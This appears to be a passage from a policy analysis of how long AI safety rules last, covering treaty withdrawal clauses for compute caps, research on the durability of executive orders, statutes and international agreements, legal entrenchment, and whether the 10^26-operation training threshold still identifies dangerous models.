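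The method is sensible, but the four-month figure probably describes a smaller project. xAI said it built its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days, but it used an existing factory building, and the cluster initially drew much less than a gigawatt. A site of the size Finke assumes would probably take longer. But a member would also need time to discover the construction and decide to leave, which leaves less time for the notice period. If a facility took four months to build, and a rival noticed after two and immediately gave four months' notice, the rival would still be bound by the treaty for two months after the facility was finished.

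The members might stay ahead of the newcomer even if they had to wait out a notice period of six months or longer. A leading member would still have its existing data centres and could start a larger training run as soon as the notice expired, while the newcomer would have to finish building and then spend weeks or months on training. Finke's scenario also brings the newcomer only up to the members' limit.

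How much warning members would have also depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Finke assumes a cap equal to about one large data centre's share of a current frontier training run. Scher and colleagues would set it far lower, at 10^24 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. If a run achieves 40% of that speed, 10^24 operations take 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or roughly 29,000 chip-days. A thousand H100s, which would fit in part of an ordinary data centre, could finish in about a month. With a cap that low, construction time is almost no guide to how much warning members would have.

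More basically, the two proposals differ in whom the notice period protects. Finke's protects a member that needs to leave because an outsider is catching up. The 12 months in Scher and colleagues' draft protect the members that stay, by giving them time to make sure the departing state has no chips left. That draft also lets members respond to an outsider by stopping it, instead of leaving, through sanctions and, if necessary, protective actions. A short notice period makes sense if members cannot prevent outsiders from building, but if they can, it mainly helps a member that wants to start racing again.

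### Does a rigid treaty invite violation?

Finke also argues that exit should be easy because members are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little control over their own decisions. He thinks this danger is especially high for AI, because governments may quickly change their minds about its risks and benefits. He also assumes that no member can switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation.

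The history of arms control offers only limited support for this. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a state leave with three months' notice, yet the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while a member, as President Boris Yeltsin later admitted. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, saying that Russia was violating it, although Russia could have left lawfully with six months' notice. North Korea also pursued nuclear weapons while still in the NPT.

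These governments could have withdrawn from their treaties but did not, or did so late. A state that withdraws openly warns its rivals and frees them to respond, while one that cheats can hope they keep complying. A withdrawal clause does little to reduce this incentive to cheat. Better inspections do more, because they make cheating harder to hide.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, fits Finke's claim somewhat better. No party could leave before the end of 1936, and Finke reports that several broke its letter or its spirit before then. But he also cites its "relative success" as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically compete. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest date its text allowed. The lack of an early exit may have kept Japan in the treaty for a while, but it did not prevent the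 naval race that followed.

A strict exit clause probably has more effect on whether states join than on whether they leave. A government that is unsure how dangerous AI will be may accept a limit it can leave in four months but refuse one if it would lose its chips by leaving. A few refusals would be tolerable for most treaties, but an AI treaty without the United States or China would leave one of the two leading developers free to continue.

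## How long orders, laws and treaties have lasted

Famous reversals, such as the end of the 2023 AI order or the American exits from the Paris Agreement, are a poor guide to how often governments undo their commitments, because few people notice the orders and treaties that stay in force. Political scientists and legal scholars have tracked thousands of orders, laws and agreements over several decades. None of their samples includes a binding rule on frontier AI, but they give a rough idea of how long such commitments usually last.

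### Executive orders

*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) used official tables to trace what happened to nearly 6,500 executive orders signed between 1937 and 18 January 2021. It found that presidents had never revoked 74% of the orders, excluding ceremonial ones such as those that create medals or close federal offices for a holiday.

Many orders complete their task and stay on the books because nobody has a reason to remove them, so the 74% includes orders that were no longer doing anything. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, all of which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Lowande and Poznansky calculate that this act accounts for about 23% of the revocations in an earlier version of the data. Most revoked orders were cancelled by a president of the signer's party, and 29% by the same president who signed them.

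To reduce the influence of such housekeeping, Lowande and Poznansky also estimated the chance that an order would be revoked during the next presidential term, which averaged 11%. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was signed under *unified government*, when one party holds the presidency and both houses of Congress.

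These comparisons build on Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), which examined revocations between 1937 and 2013. She used *survival analysis*, a set of methods from medical research for estimating how long subjects last, even when some outlive the study. Thrower considered both fixed features of an order and the changing political conditions around it. How long an order lasted depended on how closely the president who issued it agreed with Congress and with the current president, and on how strong its statutory basis was. Orders from periods of *divided government*, when the president's party does not control both houses, tended to last longer. Thrower argues that presidents facing a hostile Congress write more moderate orders, which later presidents have less reason to revoke.

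Some of these findings are fragile. When Lowande and Poznansky checked Thrower's data, they found 65 revocations attributed to the wrong president. Correcting the errors changed little, but adding or removing control variables could make most of the main effects positive, negative or uncertain. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most robust. It is also the least surprising, since a president who shares an order's aims has little reason to revoke it.

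Later orders changed 50% of the executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013, according to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents alter earlier orders. Presidents amended 21%, revoked 31% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group. Fewer than 1% of the amendments essentially rewrote an order, so a president who wants a large change usually revokes the order instead. Presidents altered fewer orders when they faced an opposing or united Congress or when their public disapproval was high.

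### Results that are hard to undo

Lowande and Poznansky's main argument is that some orders last because revoking them would achieve little. They classify an order's results as hard to undo if it does at least one of three things:

- gives up something the government cannot easily recover, such as land it sells or secrets it declassifies
- moves or physically alters property
- assigns property or staff to a particular purpose.

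About 41% of the orders met this test. Among non-ceremonial orders, presidents revoked 21% of those with hard-to-undo results and 30% of the rest. After adjusting for political conditions, Lowande and Poznansky put the difference at 6.6 percentage points for the following presidential term.

One of their case studies concerns military equipment that the federal government passes to local police. In 2015 President Obama ordered police forces to return certain items, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles, and they did so within six months. The Defense Department usually had the items destroyed, because it had no use for much of the equipment and storing it was expensive. In Michigan, the National Guard blew up old armoured vehicles during target practice. President Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but by then the vehicles no longer existed. The value of controlled equipment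 in police hands fell slightly, from about $1.17 billion at the end of Obama's presidency to $1.13 billion at the end of 2018.

The American embassy in Israel is a similar case. Trump moved it from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem in 2018, and the US government later sold the ambassador's residence near Tel Aviv. Joe Biden said during his 2020 campaign that he would not have moved the embassy but would leave it in Jerusalem.

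The 9-point gap in revocation rates probably overstates how often later presidents want to undo a result but find it too difficult. Lowande and Poznansky classified 63% of the orders by searching their titles for set phrases, and read the rest without knowing who had signed them or when. Orders "creating an emergency board" count as hard to undo, but these boards investigate labour disputes on railways and airlines and then dissolve, so nobody needs to revoke the orders. Orders imposing sanctions also count as hard to undo, although a president can often lift sanctions with a signature. Two coders agreed on 89% of a test sample, so they applied the categories consistently, but the categories may still not measure how hard each result is to reverse.

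Lowande and Poznansky treat a new government centre with its own work as hard to undo, but they usually treat a task force as reversible because it borrows existing staff and mainly produces recommendations. By that test, an AI testing centre with specialist staff should outlast a council of officials that meets a few times a year. Publication is also hard to reverse. If a law makes a developer publish its safety framework, competitors and journalists will still know what the framework contained after the law is repealed, although the developer will no longer have to publish later versions.

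Most executive orders had lasting results of this kind until the early 1950s, compared with about one in five since the Reagan administration. Lowande and Poznansky suggest that presidents have used up many of the easy opportunities, such as deciding what to do with public land. Congress also has to supply the money and property that an order uses.

A policy can also last because it creates supporters, an effect called *policy feedback*. *Persistent unilateral action* (Foster, 2024) illustrates this with cannabis. The Obama administration told federal prosecutors not to spend resources on people who followed state laws legalising the drug. That gave a legal industry time to grow in those states. Trump's first attorney general, Jeff Sessions, strongly opposed legalisation and withdrew the instructions in January 2018. Two years later, federal prosecutions of these businesses had not visibly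 resumed.

Annual audits of AI developers could have the same effect, because the firms paid to do them would have a reason to defend the requirement. But the developers who have to pay for the audits would still be the larger and better-funded group.

### The 2023 AI order compared with earlier orders

Biden issued the 2023 AI order under divided government, with Republicans controlling the House, and his successor came from the other party. Lowande and Poznansky would count most of the order's instructions to agencies as reversible. This fits their finding that orders issued under divided government are less likely to have results that are hard to undo.

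The simplest version of Lowande and Poznansky's statistical model gives a rough estimate of the risk to such an order. The model adds up a number for each condition that applies and converts the total, *z*, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). Four numbers apply to the AI order: −2.395 as the starting value, +0.518 for divided government at signing, +1.455 for a successor from the other party, and −0.979 for the combination of the last two. The model adds nothing for divided government in the next term, because Republicans held both houses when Trump took office. The total is −1.401, which gives a probability of about 20%.

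By the same calculation, the chance would have been about 13% under a Democratic successor with a friendly Congress. Under a Republican successor, the chance would have been about 10% if the order's results had been hard to undo. These figures are imprecise because few past orders share each combination of conditions, and they leave out influences such as war and inflation.

Under the model, the AI order was therefore more likely than average to be revoked, but still likely to survive Trump's term. Trump's campaign promise to revoke it was much stronger evidence than anything in the model. Revocation on the first day of a term also counts the same in the model as revocation in the final year. For the AI order, that timing determined whether companies and agencies would keep working on the reporting rule for several more years or stop immediately.

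Of Thrower's variables, divided government suggested a longer life for the AI order, while the successor's opposition suggested a shorter one. The disputed use of the Defense Production Act also suggested a shorter life, because Thrower links durability to strong statutory authority. None of these models measures what happens to the work agencies did under an order. The AI order would count simply as revoked, although much of its guidance on the government's own use of AI continued in new memos.

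Past averages may also understate the risk to recent orders. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of President Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. Biden signed 162 executive orders, and Trump revoked more than 60 of them, over a third, on 20 January 2025. The historical average is 11% over a whole term.

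The next day Trump revoked a 1994 Clinton order on environmental justice. Lowande and Poznansky had used the federal environmental justice office as an example of durable executive action, because it had outlasted opposition from Bush and from Trump in his first term. The revocation is a reason to treat 20% as a low estimate for an order that the opposing party dislikes, although one change of president does not establish a trend.

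### Statutes

Congress rarely repeals a major law outright, so researchers usually study amendments. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) asked why Congress changes some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone. Congress was more likely to amend laws passed under divided government or when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. They argue that a strong, united coalition can write a law in a way that protects it from later changes.

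This is the reverse of Thrower's result for executive orders, which lasted longer if they were issued under divided government. Both results can be right. A president writing an order alone can make it milder to avoid a fight with Congress. Under divided government, both sides must agree to a statute, and each may accept parts it dislikes and hope to change them later.

The two conditions could have opposite effects on a federal AI safety law's risk of amendment. Any law that passes in 2027 will come from a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, which suggests a higher risk. But Democratic control of both chambers may reduce disagreement between the House and the Senate. Maltzman and Shipan count amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it.

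Whyman (2016), in *The roots of legislative durability*, is more optimistic about compromise. She traced all 268,935 provisions of federal law that Congress passed between 1789 and 2012, using volumes of the United States Code, the official collection of federal statutes. Congress had deliberated at length on the most durable provisions, which usually went through several committees in both houses and came up for a vote before the final rush of a session. They also tended to come from bills that members could freely amend on the floor and that contained no unrelated material. Congress usually already had experience in the policy area.

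Whyman studies single provisions, while Maltzman and Shipan study whole laws, so the studies do not directly contradict each other. A law can keep most of its provisions while Congress amends the few that people care about most. Whyman's results also do not prove that long deliberation makes a provision last, since Congress may take more time over subjects on which a stable agreement is possible.

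Several recent attempts to pass AI legislation had few of the features that Whyman associates with durability. The moratorium on state AI laws and the chip export controls were both additions to larger bills, and Representative Obernolte hoped for a vote on the FRONTIER Act just before the session ended. Congress also has little experience regulating AI developers. Splitting the draft Great American AI Act among several committees was closer to the process Whyman describes.

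Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell's *After Enactment* (2010) tracks federal programmes rather than legal texts. It covers every domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 and finds that Congress often restructured or ended them. A Congress was most likely to restructure, end or cut funding for a programme when its party balance differed greatly from that of the Congress that had created the programme.

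These results apply more directly to a government testing centre than to a duty on companies. A centre needs money every year, so a later Congress can shrink it by cutting its funding, without amending the law that established it. A requirement that developers publish safety frameworks costs the government little, so opponents can't end it by refusing funds. They could still weaken enforcement by cutting the budget of the office that checks compliance.

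### Treaties and executive agreements

*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) found that treaties are more durable than *congressional-executive agreements*, which rest on a majority of both houses. Some legal scholars have argued the reverse, because Congress would have to take part in ending a congressional-executive agreement. A president can usually leave a treaty without a vote in Congress.

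Nyarko collected 7,966 international agreements from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's official list, covering 1982 to 2012. Only 5% were treaties approved by the Senate. Over the period, 20% of the agreements dropped off the list, after an average of 7.3 years. The data contain 129,518 yearly observations, so roughly 1.2% of agreements ended in a typical year.

Nyarko compared the two kinds of agreement using a Cox model, a standard form of survival analysis that can be written as h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx). Here h(t) is the risk that an agreement of age t will end, and h₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age. Each characteristic x, such as being a treaty, multiplies the baseline by a constant factor, e^β, and a factor below one means a lower risk. Treaties had a lower risk of ending even after Nyarko accounted for characteristics such as subject, partner country and the president who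 signed them.

Nyarko's explanation is that winning two-thirds of the Senate uses up a president's time and political support. Presidents will usually make that effort only for promises they mean to keep, so other governments can take a treaty as a sign of serious intent. If so, treaties last longer because presidents reserve them for such promises, and the ease of leaving matters less than it might seem.

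Koremenos (2019) replied in an essay, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*. The title of Swaine's *Samsons or Methuselahs* similarly distinguishes strength from old age. Many agreements are meant to end. START I, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, ran its full term and expired in December 2009, but it dropped off the list just as an abandoned agreement would. The five-year AI treaty that Finke proposes would also count as short-lived in such data, even if every member obeyed it and then let it expire as planned.

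Only 6% of the agreements in the sample had more than two parties, and many of the two-sided ones also covered routine matters. A two-sided agreement ends when either side leaves, but a treaty among many countries can continue, as the Paris Agreement did without the United States.

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Laurence Helfer made an early count of withdrawals from treaties with many members and found roughly 1,500 since 1945, across more than 5,000 treaties. Countries therefore leave treaties regularly, but exits are rare given that a single treaty can have over a hundred members. The total is a poor guide to how an AI treaty that depended on just two countries would fare, since one exit could end it.

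### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Presidents revoked 26% of non-ceremonial executive orders, and 20% of international agreements ended. The studies cover different periods and count different events, so these figures are not a reliable comparison of how durable orders and agreements are.

| Study | What it follows | What counts as an end or change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowande and Poznansky | Executive orders, 1937–2021 | A president formally revokes the order |
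| *Between Two Fires* | Executive orders, 1949–2013 | A later order amends, revokes or supersedes it |
| Maltzman and Shipan | Significant federal laws | Congress amends the law, in either direction |
| Whyman | Provisions of federal law, 1789–2012 | The provision does not last in the United States Code |
| Nyarko | International agreements, 1982–2012 | The agreement leaves the State Department's list |

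The length of observation alone makes a large difference. Presidents had more than 80 years to revoke some of the executive orders, while no agreement in Nyarko's sample was observed for more than about 30. An agreement signed in 2011 had hardly any time to fail before the data ended.

Governments also choose an instrument based partly on how much support a policy has. Foster argues that this could make laws look more durable than orders even if both were equally easy to repeal. A group with strong political support can persuade Congress to pass a law, and can later use that support to defend it. A weaker group may get only an executive order, and may then be too weak to protect it from the next president. Statutes are still legally harder to reverse, but Foster argues that some of their apparent advantage comes from the strength of their supporters.

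This matters for the 2023 AI order because the order partly substituted for a law that Congress had not passed. A statute would have been harder to repeal, but it would not have increased support for the same duties.

Governments make a similar choice with international agreements. Nyarko reports that 94% of extradition agreements were treaties, probably because of legal doubts about surrendering people to foreign governments under any other kind of agreement. Trade agreements are usually executive agreements. He adjusts for subject but cannot adjust for how badly each government wanted an agreement to last, which no list records. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) reports that governments increasingly use agreements with no legal force in place of both treaties and executive agreements. Nyarko's data do not cover such agreements, so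 they cannot be used to estimate how long the US–China dialogue on AI might last.

Researchers mostly study formal durability because official records show when a text ends. Nyarko considered measuring whether governments complied with their agreements, but compliance is hard to define and even harder to compare between, for example, a tax treaty and a nuclear one. Official records can therefore understate or overstate how long a text has an effect. The cannabis instructions still had an effect after Sessions withdrew them, while New START would count as in force until February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

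## What durability costs in speed, votes and flexibility

Supporters of a durable rule have to wait for it and drop some of its proposed duties to win votes. The table shows how long they waited and which duties they dropped in the main cases, and what has since been undone. Unless otherwise noted, times run from the first public proposal to the first binding duty.

| Measure | Time to first binding duty | Who had to agree | Concessions and limits | Reversed so far |
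|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's letter to Anthropic, 2026 | Immediate | Commerce officials | No public notice or comment | All of it, after 18 days |
| US executive order on AI, 2023 | 3 months from signature | The president | No power to stop a release | The order, after less than 15 months |
| California's SB 53 | 23 months, counting from SB 1047 | Both houses and the governor | No shutdown duty, ban on risky releases or compulsory audit | Nothing |
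| New York's RAISE Act | 22 months, ending in January 2027 | Both houses and the governor | Lower fines, later start | Nothing |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | Main duties never began | Both houses and the governor | Long wait before the duties | Replaced by a weaker law |
| EU AI Act | 3 years 9 months | Commission, Parliament and Council | Late start for the heaviest duties | Some duties postponed, one weakened |
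| FRONTIER Act | None after 6 months | Both houses (60 senators to end debate) and the president | Limits on state law, in the July version | Not yet law |
| Council of Europe AI convention | None 27 months after opening for signature | Five ratifying parties | Loose duties on private companies, exemption for national security | Not yet in force |
| Montreal Protocol | About 2½ years from the start of negotiations | At least 11 ratifying parties | Later deadlines for developing countries | Nothing; members tightened it |

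The two measures adopted fastest were also undone most completely. The slower ones, except Colorado's law, have lasted better so far, although the state frontier laws have not yet faced a hostile legislature.

### Four strategies

Democrats who defended Biden's 2023 order, such as Representative Connolly, treated it as a first step for Congress to follow. On this view, a government should act by order now because AI develops faster than legislatures act. Under an order, agencies can train staff, collect information and test definitions that a later statute can adopt. Congress followed this path with Russia, writing sanctions first imposed by order into a statute. However, a new president may revoke the order before Congress acts, and the order may make the policy look like one party's project. Supporters can reply that Congress had no AI safety statute ready in 2023, so the order did not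 displace one, and that its definition of a frontier model remained in use after the order ended. The strategy still depends on timing, because an order signed fifteen months before a change of president leaves Congress little time to pass a statute.

Others would rather wait for a statute. Anthropic wants any power to block unsafe models to rest on a law with a transparent procedure. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a December 2026 event that Congress's role "is to lead on this issue", Keith reports. Companies also have more reason to build testing teams if they expect the duty to last. But a statute may come too late. Butler did not expect Congress to enact one within a year, and Representative Obernolte, who is trying to pass one, called the process "frustratingly slow", according to Saxena. Those who would wait can reply that states can act in the meantime.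 Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. However, each new state law gives Congress more to argue about when it decides what to preempt, so state action may also delay the federal statute.

Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty on superintelligence, start from the fact that one country's law cannot bind another. If a dangerous system could be built anywhere, a country that restricts only its own developers remains exposed and may also lose its lead. But a treaty needs the consent of the governments with the most to gain from continuing, and each could postpone rules at home while it waits for the others. Supporters can answer that domestic and international rules can reinforce each other. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, describe how the US Federal Reserve and other central banks agreed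 on minimum capital for banks in the Basel Accords. An American government that wanted to weaken the requirement then faced both an independent central bank and the consequences of breaking an international agreement. Those central banks had similar aims, however, while the United States and China are military rivals.

Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that laws should lapse after 19 years. He wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not bind its successors. Madison replied that as the end date approached, every right that depended on the law would become uncertain and "the most violent struggles" would follow. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, use Madison's letter to argue that lawmakers sometimes need to take a settled question off the agenda. Supporters of expiry can reply that opponents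 will attack an important law anyway, and that a known date at least lets both sides prepare. For AI, the case for expiry is mainly that legislators know too little about future systems to write permanent rules for them.

Early expiry suits a provision that stops other governments from responding to new risks, because such a provision does more harm the longer it lasts. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's frontier AI bill, objected to a proposed freeze on state AI laws by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The case for expiry is weaker for a duty to report accidents, which is likely to be useful however the technology changes.

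### Why some rules last

Levinson and Sachs use *entrenchment* to mean anything that makes political change harder. It is *formal* when it comes from the rules for changing a law, such as a two-thirds vote requirement. It is *functional* when a policy leaves those rules as they are but changes who will defend it or who gets to decide.

The main example is Social Security, the US public pension system. Congress can repeal it by the same procedure as any other statute. Older Americans were not an especially powerful group before it existed, but the programme gave them money and a reason to organise in its defence. President Franklin Roosevelt planned for this, saying that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it.

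A government can also weaken its opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin Republicans restricted collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. A government can also move decisions to people who are harder to replace. Levinson and Sachs cite research arguing that Democrats in Congress supported the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 partly because they expected to lose the White House, and stricter procedures would make it harder for a Republican president to undo Roosevelt's New Deal regulations. Those procedures still slow the repeal of agency regulations today.

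### Who would defend an AI rule?

Auditors are the most obvious candidates, and financial auditing suggests how much they could protect. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which led to mandatory outside audits of large companies' financial controls. Large companies still have to comply, but Congress permanently exempted smaller ones in 2010 after they complained about the cost. An AI auditor might have only three or four possible customers and might hesitate to lobby against them. Fiefia told the December event that Utah legislators were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

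Firms that have already complied with a rule may defend it too. In 2018 American electricity companies asked the first Trump administration to keep limits on mercury pollution because they had already spent more than $18 billion to meet them. The administration withdrew part of the legal justification in 2020 but kept the limits. This motive is weaker for AI developers, because a safety framework costs far less than equipment for a power station, and most of the cost is staff time that a company can stop paying for when the duty ends. Developers would have more reason to defend a rule that made them build expensive testing or security facilities, especially if repeal would let new competitors avoid the expense.

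Insurers have saved a safety rule before. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. State Farm, a large car insurer, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not adequately justified the change. State Farm stood to pay for injuries that the rule would prevent. An insurer that covers companies against cyberattacks would have a similar interest in incident reporting and security rules for AI. It would have less interest in rules against the worst catastrophes, because the losses would be too large for insurers to pay, and they usually exclude such losses or cap their coverage of them.

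All of these groups are far smaller than Social Security's constituency. The people whom a frontier safety rule protects may never know that it prevented an accident, so they are unlikely to organise to defend it. If a rule depends on auditors and insurers to defend it, they may also shape it to their needs, with more paid reviews and less attention to catastrophic risk.

### Can a legislature bind its successors?

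Supporters of a rule might prefer to write protection against repeal into the law. But in the United States, the accepted principle is that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors", as the Supreme Court put it in 1996. Posner and Vermeule want to abandon that principle.

Posner and Vermeule divide a protected statute into two parts. *P* is the policy, for example that AI developers must hire an auditor, and *R* is a rule that repealing P requires two-thirds of each house. A later majority could try to repeal R first and then P. Posner and Vermeule answer that R can be written to protect itself too. A later majority could also evade the rule by redefining "developer" or telling officials to ignore violations, but they point out that judges already deal with evasion of ordinary laws.

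Posner and Vermeule's main argument for letting lawmakers make a law harder to repeal is that governments sometimes need to make believable promises. Lenders may charge a government less interest if a later majority cannot easily refuse to repay them. By the same reasoning, a company might invest more in safety testing if it knew that competitors could not soon get the testing requirement repealed. Posner and Vermeule add that lawmakers can already make a law less stable than usual by giving it an end date, so they should also be able to make one more stable.

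Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, reply that this would let Congress make something like constitutional amendments by majority vote. They argue that the Constitution's framers adopted the older British practice against entrenchment. As policy, they would normally accept entrenchment only if a law passed by the same large majority that its repeal would require. The larger majority should improve the law's quality and so offset the danger of entrenching it. On this view, an AI audit duty that passed the Senate with 60 votes could not require 67 for repeal.

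Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, thinks strict entrenchment is probably impossible in Congress. The Constitution lets each house set its own procedures, so a later Congress can ignore an earlier one's voting rule and treat its own law as valid. Congress can still make change more awkward, which Doran calls "soft entrenchment". For example, in 2011 it capped its own spending for ten years and provided for automatic cuts if it exceeded the caps. Later Congresses relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018.

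Doran's view seems closer to how Congress behaves. An AI statute could include a clause against repeal, but the clause would mainly embarrass legislators who overrode it. Senate votes and organised supporters would protect the law better.

### The case against durability

A rule that is hard to remove is also hard to correct. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

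Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, studies what happens to laws that are almost impossible to amend, including ordinary statutes as well as the US Constitution. When he wrote, Congress had not significantly amended the Clean Air Act since 1990, despite growing concern about climate change. Merrill also cites research showing that Congress overrode court interpretations of its statutes roughly fifteen times a year in the 1990s and about three times a year after 1998. He blames party polarisation and Congress's inability to increase its output to match the demand for new law.

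He describes several harms. People have to live under laws that reflect the concerns of earlier legislators, even after conditions have changed. Lawmakers and judges also stop learning from each other, because Congress no longer responds when a court's reading produces a bad result. Power then moves from elected legislators to judges, who increasingly rely on their own past decisions because they have no newer instructions from Congress.

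Judges can adapt a vague phrase such as "unreasonable risk", but they cannot reinterpret a number, so the Constitution still guarantees a jury in federal civil cases over more than twenty dollars. Outdated numbers caused a more serious problem for the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which required places with a history of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. The act chose those places by a formula based on election data from the 1960s and 1970s. Congress renewed the act in 2006 without updating the formula, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck the formula down as out of date. The approval requirement depended on the formula, so it has had almost no effect since.

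Rigidity may not make a text last longer. Merrill cites studies of national constitutions in which the moderately hard to amend lasted longest. A constitution as hard to amend as the American one would be expected to last about thirteen years, so the US Constitution is a large exception. Constitutions differ from AI statutes, and countries with unstable politics may write more rigid constitutions, which could explain some of the pattern. But the finding fits the EU's decision to postpone its duties for high-risk AI.

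Merrill thinks the basic structure of government should be stable and that economic policy should adapt more quickly. An AI law contains both kinds of provision. The duty to report a serious accident could stand for decades, while the list of models it covers may need revision every year.

### Does 10^26 still find the most dangerous models?

The threshold of 10^26 operations, which state laws copied from Biden's order of October 2023, can go out of date. It covers more models as companies spend more on training, and the models below it become more capable as companies learn to train more efficiently.

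Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take 10^26 × 2^(−t/8) operations *t* months later. By December 2026, after 38 months, that is about 3.7 × 10^24, or a twenty-seventh as many. This figure is very uncertain, since the study's range of five to fourteen months per halving puts it anywhere between about 5 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25. The study also used data only up to 2023, and it measured how well models predict text, not how dangerous they are.

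R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek reported that R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. R1 was built on a model that used 37 billion parameters for each word fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. A standard approximation multiplies these two numbers by six, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Even with the extra training that produced R1, the total was probably below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below 10^26.

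Reasoning models such as R1 further weaken the training-computation threshold, because they improve their answers with extra computation after a user asks a question, which the threshold does not cover.

The largest models have also passed the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI also judged that OpenAI probably used less training computation for GPT-5 than for the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5, so more computation did not always mean a better model. Leading developers usually keep these figures secret, so outsiders can only estimate where the models of 2026 stand.

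Evidence from 2026 is less direct. Anthropic claimed that less capable models could find the same software flaws as Claude Fable 5, though it had an interest in saying so. If the claim is right, the danger that prompted a federal order was not confined to the most advanced models. The Trump administration also defined covered models by their cyber abilities instead of their training computation.

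The threshold therefore probably still identifies most of the companies at the frontier, but it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. That is good enough for a duty to publish a general safety policy, since one large model brings the developer under the law, but a smaller system with dangerous abilities can escape duties that apply model by model. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold, which would keep the number of regulated companies small. It would not let them lower it, which they would have to do to keep covering the same abilities as training becomes more efficient.

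### Keeping the duty and changing the details

Legislators can fix a duty in law and let an agency update the details. Merrill points out that policy is easier to amend when it is delegated to an agency than when it is written into a statute. An agency could replace the 10^26 threshold with a test of a model's abilities without another vote in Congress. It could also set the test so high that no model met it. Levinson and Sachs cite the legal scholar Jonathan Macey, who argued that an agency responsible for a single industry is especially open to that industry's influence. The under secretary for AI security proposed in the FRONTIER Act would oversee just one industry. American courts have also been less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so Congress would have to state the delegated power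 clearly.

A *scheduled review* leaves the decision with legislators but makes someone examine the rule regularly. California's SB 53 tells the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and developer. The legislature can ignore the advice, much as Congress left the voting formula alone in 2006. Developers can also use each review to ask for weaker duties. When Congress closed military bases after the Cold War, it kept inaction from blocking the closures by having an independent commission draw up a list that took effect unless Congress rejected all of it. A similar procedure could update an AI threshold, although whoever appointed the commission could also use it to relax the threshold without a vote.

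*Sunset clauses* force legislators to decide whether to renew a law, but the result depends on who would lose if it ended. President George W. Bush's tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were due to expire in 2010. Levinson and Sachs describe them as designed for renewal, because taxpayers who had received the cuts would resist losing them. Congress extended them and later made most of them permanent. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, has been harder to renew and lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. In June 2026 ArcaMax reported that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency were among the reasons a long-term renewal had stalled. An AI safety duty would probably also be hard to renew, since its benefits are spread thinly and its costs fall on a few companies with good lobbyists. A sunset clause would be less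 risky if the old duty continued until legislators voted on a replacement.

*Technical annexes* put the details in a separate part of a law or treaty that is easier to amend. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III. It can treat a model below 10^25 operations as one of the most advanced if it meets criteria in Annex XIII, such as the model's abilities and number of users. This partly corrects the weakness of a fixed threshold. But the Commission can also remove uses from Annex III that it finds no longer pose significant risks, and few voters follow changes to an annex.

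Annexes and delegated rules often depend on outside technical standards, which can be late or favour the companies whose experts help write them. Matt Schruers, who speaks for technology companies, wants AI audits to draw on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. That could make audits more consistent, but if a duty cannot begin until the standard is finished, its opponents have a reason to delay the standard. A provisional default, like the computing threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order, avoids this problem.
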